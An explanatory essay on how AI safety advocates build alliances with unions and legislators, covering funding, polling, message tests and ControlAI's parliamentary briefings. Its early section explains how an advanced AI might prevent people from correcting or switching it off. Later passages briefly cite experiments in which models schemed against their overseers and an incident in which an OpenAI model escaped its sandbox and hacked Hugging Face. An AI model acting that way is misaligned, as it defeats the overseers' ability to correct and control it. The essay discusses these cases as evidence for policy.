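# Engaging labour unions and politicians of all parties on the risks of advanced AI

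## Who the advocates, unions and legislators are

AI safety advocates are people and groups that campaign for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. For years they talked mostly to scientists, officials and AI companies. Since about 2024, many have sought allies among legislators of every party, labour unions, churches, and civil society groups that have their own disputes with the technology industry. Most of this work happens in the United States and Britain. Its aims range from a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems to reporting requirements for the companies that build them.

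The union officials and legislators whom advocates approach usually have other worries. A union official might be concerned about software that times warehouse workers, and a state senator about the effect of data centres on electricity bills. They can join an alliance without believing that AI could kill everyone, and most don't believe it, so the terms of these alliances matter a great deal.

### What the advocates fear

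Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. The fear of it starts with how engineers make AI systems. They train a system on enormous amounts of data and then test what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply inspect it to learn what goals it has ended up with. If a weak system has the wrong goals, people can correct it or switch it off. But a system that plans better than its makers might foresee this and prevent it, since almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off. Advocates use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Extinction risk is the possibility that it then causes the death of all humans, perhaps only as a side effect of pursuing something else.

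Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in a statement of support for the British campaign group ControlAI that any rules strict enough to work would be impossible for AI companies to meet today, since the companies don't understand their own systems.

A different worry is that AI that does obey could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. A government or company that wants to do something harmful needs thousands of soldiers, clerks and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse, leak or strike. If machines can do their work, refusing has less effect. This should be the easiest of the fears to explain to a union, whose power comes from its members' ability to stop working.

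Experts disagree about how serious the risk is. Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Yet the three most-cited AI researchers have all signed a statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. These positions are more compatible than they seem, since someone can think the danger is not imminent and still want governments to work on it.

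The harms AI already causes differ from extinction risk in their evidence and remedies. Employers use software to monitor staff and sort job applicants, companies cite AI when they cut jobs, and police relying on a faulty algorithm have arrested the wrong person. These harms have identifiable victims, and often a regulator or court that can hear their complaints. The case for extinction risk rests on reasoning about systems more capable than today's, supported by laboratory experiments. A contract clause on workplace monitoring does not slow the training of a new model, and a ban on superintelligence would still let employers use monitoring software in warehouses. Job loss belongs partly to both categories, since a company that set out to automate all mental work would, by the definition above, be trying to build superintelligence.

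The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind nearer harms such as job losses and damage to human relationships.

### What the groups want, and who pays

ControlAI wants an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). It had between 9 and 15 full-time staff over 2025 and early 2026. Its *About Us* page describes a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that can lobby without a cap and need not name its donors publicly. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour), its leaders put the chance of winning a ban at about 10 per cent on $50 million a year and about 30 per cent on $500 million. These figures are the campaigners' own guesses,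 and the document asks for money.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, also wants an international halt. It spent most of its history on technical research into controlling AI, but came to doubt that the research would be ready in time. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

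The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014, moved from asking for a pause in 2023 to opposing superintelligence in a 2025 statement. A guest commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, describes that statement as a call for prohibition until there is scientific consensus.

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, asks for a pause on the most advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. It organises volunteers in more than 15 countries and has run on less than $600,000 over three years. PauseAI US, which outsiders often confuse with PauseAI, is a separate organisation with its own leadership. It sends volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts.

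Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation want lighter rules that leave companies free to keep building AI. Both press for measures such as safety testing, disclosure and whistleblower protection. Encode began as a youth organisation and works on state and federal bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma.

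The movement's money comes from a few donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, among the most influential. Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, and the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists each grant. The evaluators recommended about $34 million in 2025, including $516,000 for Encode and $1.6 million for MIRI, nearly $1.4 million of it in pledges to match other donations. Two of the evaluators, Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI, though their panel accounted for only $46,000 of its award. The same round included $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

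FLI is far richer than the rest. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Finances* page. At that rate, it spends PauseAI's three-year total in about five days. FLI takes no money from AI companies or governments, and says that Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency programmer and by far its largest donor, has no say in its decisions. Tallinn, another donor, sits on its five-member board.

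FLI also describes more than 1,800 donations from a wide range of donors. That is true over its lifetime but a little misleading about its current funding. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor supplied 99 per cent of revenue, and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. Part of Buterin's 2021 gift serves as an endowment, so Lightcone, a sister organisation, may well be passing on money from that gift, though the accounts do not go back far enough to show this.

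A legislator or union president who asks who funds the advocates will therefore hear about technology fortunes. Opponents use this to argue that the advocates promote regulation that would favour Anthropic, the AI company in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. Anthropic has answered that all AI companies need more scrutiny, itself included. The charge fits rules that a careful company already meets, which could help it against sloppier rivals, better than it fits a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many advocates risk being too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

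### What a union can give a campaign

A union is an organisation of workers that bargains with employers over pay and conditions. Its contract binds the employer, so bargaining is one of the few ways to put an enforceable limit on AI without passing a law, at least within one firm or industry. Unions can back their demands with the threat of a strike. Their members can also ring legislators' offices as constituents and knock on doors before an election, and advocacy groups with a dozen staff have no comparable membership.

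A union federation, such as the AFL-CIO in the United States or the TUC in Britain, unites many unions. The member unions generally sign contracts and lead strikes themselves. The federation can offer lobbyists who already know the relevant committees, and an endorsement that shows politicians where organised labour stands. Federations move slowly because they have to keep the support of member unions with opposed interests.

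The building trades unions represent construction workers such as electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. They matter here because their members build data centres. A nurse or a screenwriter may see AI as a threat to her job, while an electrician may see it as a source of several years of well-paid work. These unions also have allies in both main American parties, so their support is valuable and their opposition can defeat a bill that other unions like.

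A campaign can also make strikes part of its story. Waging Nonviolence (2025), a magazine about protest movements, called for an AI safety movement that would link the Hollywood writers' strike to walkouts by technology workers, and link wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings of existential risk.

### Ministers, backbenchers and two American rules

In Britain, ministers run government departments and the government controls most of Parliament's time. A backbencher is a member of Parliament without a government post or a leading role in the opposition. Backbenchers can vote, ask questions, sign statements, propose amendments and introduce bills. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, has introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI against superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because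 Parliament has so little time for them.

ControlAI has nonetheless built its British campaign on backbenchers and members of the unelected House of Lords, while the industry goes to ministers. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 lawmakers support the campaign. In official disclosures for the five quarters to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or other pro-AI organisations, and roughly one with ControlAI (*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*). The post comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, who acknowledge that access to ministers and briefings for backbenchers are not directly comparable. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. The gap is still enormous, and ministers are the ones who make government decisions.

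In the United States, members of Congress do not run departments, and party leaders and committee chairs largely decide which bills reach a vote. An ordinary member can still force an issue into a hearing or be the lead sponsor of a bill. Much of the contact is with staff, who read the material and advise the member.

Preemption is a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. It is a risk for every state campaign on AI, because a coalition can work on a state law for two years and then lose it to one clause in a federal bill.

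A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including on advertisements, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate that spending with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes well-funded super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump, that label the advocates "doomers". Some legislators will weigh that money before they sign anything.

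### From open letters to alliances

For about a decade, the advocates focused on elite institutions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging these institutions to take existential risk seriously, which created a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, but no major laboratory stopped. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear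 war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement called for no specific action, which probably made it easier to sign.

Neither document had reached many legislators. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk when ControlAI started contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. Miotti and colleagues report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never heard of the 2023 statement. When they did hear of it, they were not impressed by a single signature from years ago, and felt that people who expected human extinction would surely speak out more.

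ControlAI explains the change of approach by saying that politicians and the public did not know about the risks because the worried experts had not told them plainly. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and runs the non-profit Palisade Research, similarly decided that there were now plenty of findings on how AI can evade human control but too few people to explain them. PauseAI's leaders blame incentives. They say a politician can believe a briefing and still do nothing if no voter mentions the subject, and that a member of the European Parliament told them more or less this in early 2026. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even ingenious policy is useless if it has to fit what politicians currently find acceptable, so advocates must first change what is acceptable.

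Anger at AI companies had spread on both the left and the right, which gave advocates an opening. Ben Cumming of FLI pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and labour unions had endorsed the same declaration of AI policy priorities. Advocates now also pay for publicity. One sponsored YouTube video brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for everything on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. FLI has funded 30 media projects.

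Not everyone who worries about advanced AI supports the turn to building a popular movement. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that people join a movement for specific demands and take any change in them as betrayal, while useful AI policy has to keep changing. By contrast, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggests that a technical community warned of the danger before it had a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to climate campaigners, who made a global problem tangible by linking it to things like traffic pollution.

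Critics who care most about present harms distrust the whole message about the risks of advanced AI. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with talk of future risks. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy works on fairness and accountability, says the money on both sides has polarised the field just when civil rights need attention.

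The advocates disagree about how much to accommodate such people. FLI signs declarations with groups that do not share its worst fears. ControlAI talks only about extinction, and Miotti and colleagues think vague public dislike of AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful, because it leads governments to adopt half-measures.

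## Choosing the request and the message

Before asking for a meeting, an advocate has to decide how much to request and which harm to name first. Campaigns tend to link the two decisions, so those that want a ban on superintelligence open with extinction, and those that want rules for chatbots open with harm to children. But an advocate can open with lost jobs and still request the ban. Much of the disagreement over broad and narrow coalitions comes from forgetting that the two decisions can be made separately.

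### The size of the request

Transparency rules are among the smallest requests. They require companies to publish how they test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. A legislator can back them without having an opinion on whether AI could cause extinction, and a careful company can accept them. They disappoint people who think the companies should stop, because a developer can describe a danger accurately and still build the system. Companies may also fight a modest request. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans, audits and a way to shut models down, and large AI companies fought it until the governor vetoed it.

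Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing its most powerful systems. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 68 per cent preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, and 20 per cent a lighter approach. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries that varied the features of proposed regulations, similarly found that people on average favoured government authority over private authority, and international rules over national ones.

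Proposing licensing loses support among people who distrust agencies. In the focus groups for Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the conservatives grudgingly accepted specific measures but disliked the idea of "more regulation". Some of the liberals expected companies to flout the rules or officials to bungle them.

A conditional ban forbids superintelligence until developers meet some test, such as showing that they can control it. It doesn't restrict today's chatbots or medical software, so people can support it whether or not they like those products. It loses the support of companies trying to build superintelligence and of anyone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction. It also worries legislators who expect China to carry on regardless. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups raised this worry, though most of them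 supported a binding international agreement.

A general stand against AI could attract illustrators, teachers and people who live near data centres, but it repels people who find AI useful. *UK Compass*, a survey of British opinion from December 2025, found that 80 per cent of ethnic minority respondents had used AI tools, compared with 57 per cent of White British respondents, and that they were nearly twice as likely to be excited about AI. The building trades would also have a reason to stay away, because data centres provide them with work.

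The AI Policy Institute made voters choose between requests of different sizes:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The wording helped the middle option to what looks like a clear win. The standards included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, so voters had little reason to suspect that such guardrails might fail. MIRI bases its case for a halt on the claim that nobody knows how to build them.

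In the same poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, but only 21 per cent chose the ban, even though it too would have lasted only until research proved the systems safe. Part of the gap comes from the ban's lower threshold, since it applied to anything more powerful than today's systems. Part of it probably comes from the format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. Legislators always have alternatives, so an advocate who quotes the 82 per cent to a senator should expect the senator to prefer the milder bill.

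### MIRI's argument for a narrow request

Some people have urged MIRI to oppose AI art and robotic weapons as well, on the grounds that "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the reasons for refusing. The argument has four premises:

1. A rogue superintelligence would threaten everyone, whatever they think about AI art, drones, self-driving cars or AI in schools. They therefore share an interest in preventing it.
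2. Preventing it takes agreement between many countries and factions, some of them divided internally. No group of people who agree about everything is large enough.
3. Each extra demand drives out the people who reject it.
4. Opponents can cooperate against one threat while they go on fighting about the rest. During the Cold War, each side saw the other as a terrible danger, but they still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on non-proliferation treaties.

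A campaign against superintelligence should therefore not include other issues. People who care about deepfakes or drone warfare should work on those problems separately, and MIRI says it will gladly work with them on superintelligence.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. Everyone has an interest in staying alive, but people join a coalition because they believe they are in danger, and the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no more reason to join if the coalition promises to leave AI art out of its message.

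Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. If three unrelated demands each have the support of 60 per cent of legislators, only about 22 per cent support all three. This is a serious problem for an open letter, where every signatory endorses every line. But a legislator will often vote for a bill that contains one thing she wants and two she can put up with, so adding a clause to a bill can gain votes as well as lose them.

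The Cold War comparison also leaves out how people came to believe in the threat. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early campaigners against nuclear weapons had pictures of Hiroshima and their own memories of the Second World War. Campaigners against superintelligence have no such event to point to.

Even so, the argument is good in itself. Taking a position on AI art does not strengthen a request for an international halt, and it makes enemies.

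### The case for a broad agenda

Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so it needs allies whose members can put pressure on politicians and companies. Those members will mobilise over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy calls such grievances "symptoms" and says the disease is an unaccountable group of billionaires seeking enormous power. In his view, campaigners against extinction risk are fighting the same group from another angle.

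Turnout at one protest gives his view some support. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, though the city has a long history of civil disobedience. John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now and whose main fear is extinction, thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

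Sherman's case also shows the risk of angry language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead public engagement, because clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

Other advocates would organise the broad coalition around a single complaint, that a tiny elite is deciding how everyone will live with AI. They demand public control over how companies develop and use AI, with rules as strict as those for dangerous pathogens. They also want AI safety people to stop lecturing opponents of data centres about their mistakes, since correcting them without sympathy confirms to them that the experts look down on them.

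This complaint seems to cross party lines. In *UK Compass*, "reining in billionaire tech power" was the only way of describing AI regulation that appealed to both Green voters and supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. But this message describes loss of control badly, because a superintelligence built by an elected government would be just as hard to switch off. If a campaign spent two years attacking billionaires, its supporters might be happy with a publicly owned superintelligence.

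A small British alliance has combined the two agendas. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that works on AI's existing harms. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, about 300 people came and the two groups were equally represented. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) lists their joint demands, including binding citizens' assemblies on AI and a global pause on frontier research (work on the most advanced systems). The alliance kept the larger request, but it has not yet had to bargain over a bill.

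### Would a coalition won on jobs pass the right laws?

According to Transformer, Leicht objects that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk, the one it most needs to keep. For example, a bill might contain money for worker retraining, age checks for chatbots and limits on training new models, and the companies might offer to accept the first two if the third is dropped. The union would get its retraining and the parents their age checks, so most of the coalition would be satisfied, but the advocates who built it would be left with a law that does nothing about loss of control.

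How bad this is depends on which measures survive. Age checks and money for retraining workers would leave a company free to train any AI system it liked. Incident reports, independent tests before release and whistleblower protection are more useful, because they can apply both to a chatbot that harms a teenager and to a system that evades its operators. A local ban on data centres might slow growth in computing power, but companies can build elsewhere.

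Support for such bans is also weaker than it looks. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 per cent of voters chose a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, 38 per cent chose the ban and 47 per cent chose the data centre. Those guardrails combined protection against extreme risks with help such as worker retraining, which is roughly the package a broad coalition would write. Voters are willing to accept that package, but the poll can't show which parts would remain after a year of negotiation.

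The Engagious groups offer a better answer to Leicht. Participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Several of these concern the most powerful systems: government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. So an advocate may not need to persuade people of her view on extinction before they back something useful. But none of the six would stop a company from building superintelligence, so the finding helps Encode or Americans for Responsible Innovation more than it helps ControlAI.

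In 2025, California's legislature passed rules for companion chatbots and, in the same session, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. In this one case, concern about children did not crowd out SB 53. But the two were separate bills, so legislators did not have to trade one for the other.

Leicht is therefore right about broad requests, at least where the parts can be separated. His objection is much weaker against a campaign that talks about many harms but asks for one thing. A coalition can also agree in advance which clause nobody will trade away. But a union has little reason to keep that promise once it has won its own clause, unless it wants the advocates' help again.

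McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever takes part will shape the result. A diluted law is a poor outcome, but the fair comparison is with the law that would have passed without the advocates, which might contain nothing about loss of control.

### What the message experiments measured

Critics of the extinction message often say that it distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 were British and the rest were American. They read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in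 the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. People still thought immediate harms were more likely. The second study gave the critics some support, because the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests (P = 0.051), and the third and largest study found no such drop.

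*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, concludes that the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms "simply is not true". That is too strong, because people can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The distraction claim is also the reverse of Leicht's objection, which is that present harms crowd out concern about extinction.

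Trippenbach and colleagues studied which message would make people act, which is closer to what a campaigner wants to know. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last.

In the paper's results, existential risk ranked last or second-last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they write in their abstract that it came last "across all demographics". Trump voters and the oldest participants responded more than others to messages about weapons of mass destruction, so this may be the easiest catastrophic risk to raise with a conservative audience.

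This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the winner would get anyone to sign a petition or whether the loser would put anyone off. Each theme was also tested with only three sentences, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The researchers work for campaigning and communications groups, including the Seismic Foundation, that already favoured focusing on nearer harms. To their credit, they report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

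A union officer might be able to make that connection for them, but Trippenbach and colleagues give no separate results for union members. Concern about job losses also differs by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, planned an experiment to measure actions such as signing a petition. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, warned that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it. The resulting trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition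 for AI regulation.

According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. So the harm that alarms people most may not be the one they act on. They may be more likely to act on a nearby data centre, because they can attend a planning meeting about it.

Environmental messages can also help opponents of regulation. In an experiment on 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies.

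In July and August 2026, Engagious ran dial tests of whole speeches, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

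The second script replaced the executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a closed test environment) and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concludes that a speaker should begin with present problems, move to this incident, and only then raise catastrophe and the remedies.

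That is useful, but it falls well short of proof. Engagious does not give the number of participants or name the sponsor. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

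*UK Compass* used the same dial method on five policy messages. The messages that did best named who was responsible, what would happen to people and what the government should do about it. Hopeful messages that named nobody did well at first, but did much worse once people thought them over.

Given these results, whether to lead with extinction is less settled than either side suggests. Extinction looks like a bad opening for a petition or a rally. But all these tests used members of the public, who have many other worries and no duty to think about AI, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on legislators. ControlAI leads with extinction in private briefings, where a legislator has set aside time and can ask questions, and many British lawmakers have backed its campaign.

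### One risk, three listeners

Suppose an advocate wants a ban on superintelligence until developers can show that they can control it. In one week she meets a conservative state legislator, a union officer and a pastor. All three should hear the same core:

> Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Nobody knows how to guarantee that people could correct it or switch it off. Some leading researchers think it could kill everyone, and others think that is far-fetched. I think the danger is serious enough to forbid building it until someone can show that it would be under control.

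With the legislator, she can open with the Hugging Face incident and national security, and describe a specific prohibition instead of "more regulation". She should raise China before he does and explain why she wants an international agreement. She must not suggest that the ban would bind only foreigners or need no officials to enforce it. She also has to describe the incident accurately. It showed that a model could leave a test environment and attack another company. This is serious, but the model was not a superintelligence and nobody died.

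She can open the conversation with the union officer by talking about jobs and the power to strike, but she should be careful not to promise too much. The ban would not affect today's workplace software, and she should say so before the officer finds out from someone else. If the union's members build data centres, she should admit that the ban could cost them work. The officer may then ask for a clause on layoffs in return. That would change the request, so she can't agree to it without telling the legislator.

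The pastor may care most about how AI affects people's sense of their own worth, or about lonely teenagers who confide in chatbots. Engagious found that "dehumanizing" worked with both liberals and conservatives. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement among US voters in Institute for Family Studies polling included the claim that AI "works to undermine America". The advocate can talk about human dignity if she means it. She shouldn't fake religious faith or imply that her ban would make today's chatbots safe for children.

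An advocate can change her opening, examples and vocabulary for each audience, but she cannot change her estimate of the danger, her account of what the law would do, or what she says about who pays her salary. If extinction is her real reason for coming, she should tell the legislator, the officer and the pastor before they decide whether to help. They may well end up at the same press conference, and they will compare what she told them.

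## Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff draft specific policies against superintelligence, take them directly to legislators, civil servants, journalists and anyone else involved in democratic decisions, and ask each person for a public position. In the UK, they have mostly met individual MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, and about three staff work on it.

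The work follows a fixed order: cold contact, a briefing, a request, a public statement, and then action in Parliament. Fewer legislators remain at each step, so how successful a campaign looks depends heavily on which step is counted.

### Getting the meeting

leticiagarcia (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the method from the inside. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures.

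She started by looking for people who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and there were few of them. Writing to strangers worked better than she expected. When they didn't answer, she kept writing. A parliamentarian gets far more mail than anyone could read, so silence after two emails usually means nobody saw them. She says nobody ever got angry with her for this and a few people thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she asked which colleague might also be interested, and sometimes asked for an introduction.

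Legislators accept these meetings partly because they have few staff. An MP typically has three to five, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. leticiagarcia estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A 45-minute briefing gives these offices research they have no time to do themselves and lets them ask basic questions without embarrassment.

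Two ControlAI staff usually attend, so one can concentrate on building trust and the other on explaining clearly. They look up the member's past speeches beforehand. They try new arguments on parliamentary staffers first, because staffers are franker than their bosses about what they didn't understand. They keep about 80 per cent of the pitch the same from one meeting to the next and experiment with the rest.

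### What the adviser says

The adviser begins by handing the legislator the 2023 statement on extinction risk, with its list of signatories. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. The legislator reads down the page, sometimes remarking that Bill Gates is on it too, and becomes curious about what worries these people, so the adviser can then explain the technology. If she began by asserting that AI could kill everyone, the legislator would reasonably ask how, and she would have to prove it on her own authority, of which an employee of a small campaign group has very little.

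Some legislators answer that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some former employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good reply to the charge of hype, but it doesn't show that the warnings are right. A list of signatories also leaves out every expert who disagrees. A legislator who signs because Hinton did will have no answer when another professor says Hinton is wrong.

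leticiagarcia seems aware of this, because she puts a lot of effort into arguments that legislators can repeat in their own words. The main one is that AI is "grown, not built". Many people assume that if a system behaves in some way, an engineer must have programmed it to. Once they learn that developers train AI instead, loss of control sounds less like science fiction. She supports this with experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, in which leading models schemed against the people overseeing them.

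She also asks questions to find out what a sceptical legislator takes for granted. One parliamentarian was calm because they assumed a company's board would stop any unacceptable project. leticiagarcia suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Other legislators think a machine would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone.

Another argument is that AI developers, like the makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft, should have to show that a product is safe before the public uses it. Anyone who rejects this has to claim either that the existing rules are too strict or that AI is a different kind of thing. The comparison strongly supports licensing but gives weaker support to a ban, since governments do let people build bridges. Engineers know what load a bridge must bear, but there is no agreed test that a superintelligence would have to pass. ControlAI could reply that the missing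 test is why nobody should build one.

To show that voters care, the adviser brings a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release. She also brings newspaper cuttings, which legislators often ask to keep.

### What the signatories agree to

ControlAI asks everyone to sign its *Campaign Statement*, which invites MPs and peers to let the group publish their names and faces as supporters.

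The text is milder than ControlAI's own position because signatories don't have to say how likely extinction is and don't ask for a ban. Its first sentence correctly reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The signatories then agree that specialised AI is useful and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

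ControlAI's policies, as leticiagarcia listed them in 2025, went much further than the statement. They included an independent regulator, licences for training large models and for running large computing facilities, and a power to prohibit superintelligence outright. ControlAI's page for the general public also asks for prohibition. A legislator who signs the statement is therefore supporting regulation, but has not promised to vote for a ban.

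A legislator's signature is worth something. When ControlAI started, people told it that no legislator would sign a text that mentioned extinction. leticiagarcia points out that parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that she has wasted their time, so praise for a briefing means little. She pays attention to whether they sign, make an introduction or offer to sponsor an event.

### Why background mattered more than party

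leticiagarcia found that a member's background usually mattered more than their party, although she had expected large differences between the parties before her first meeting. Members who had technical training, or who had worked on legislation such as the European Union's data protection rules, approached the subject differently from party colleagues who had done neither.

ControlAI could give Labour and Conservative members the same account, partly because neither party had made opposition to AI safety part of its identity. A Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government that followed kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute and promised to put it on a legal footing. ControlAI changed only the request at the end, asking Labour members to keep their own government's promise and Conservatives to hold the government to it.

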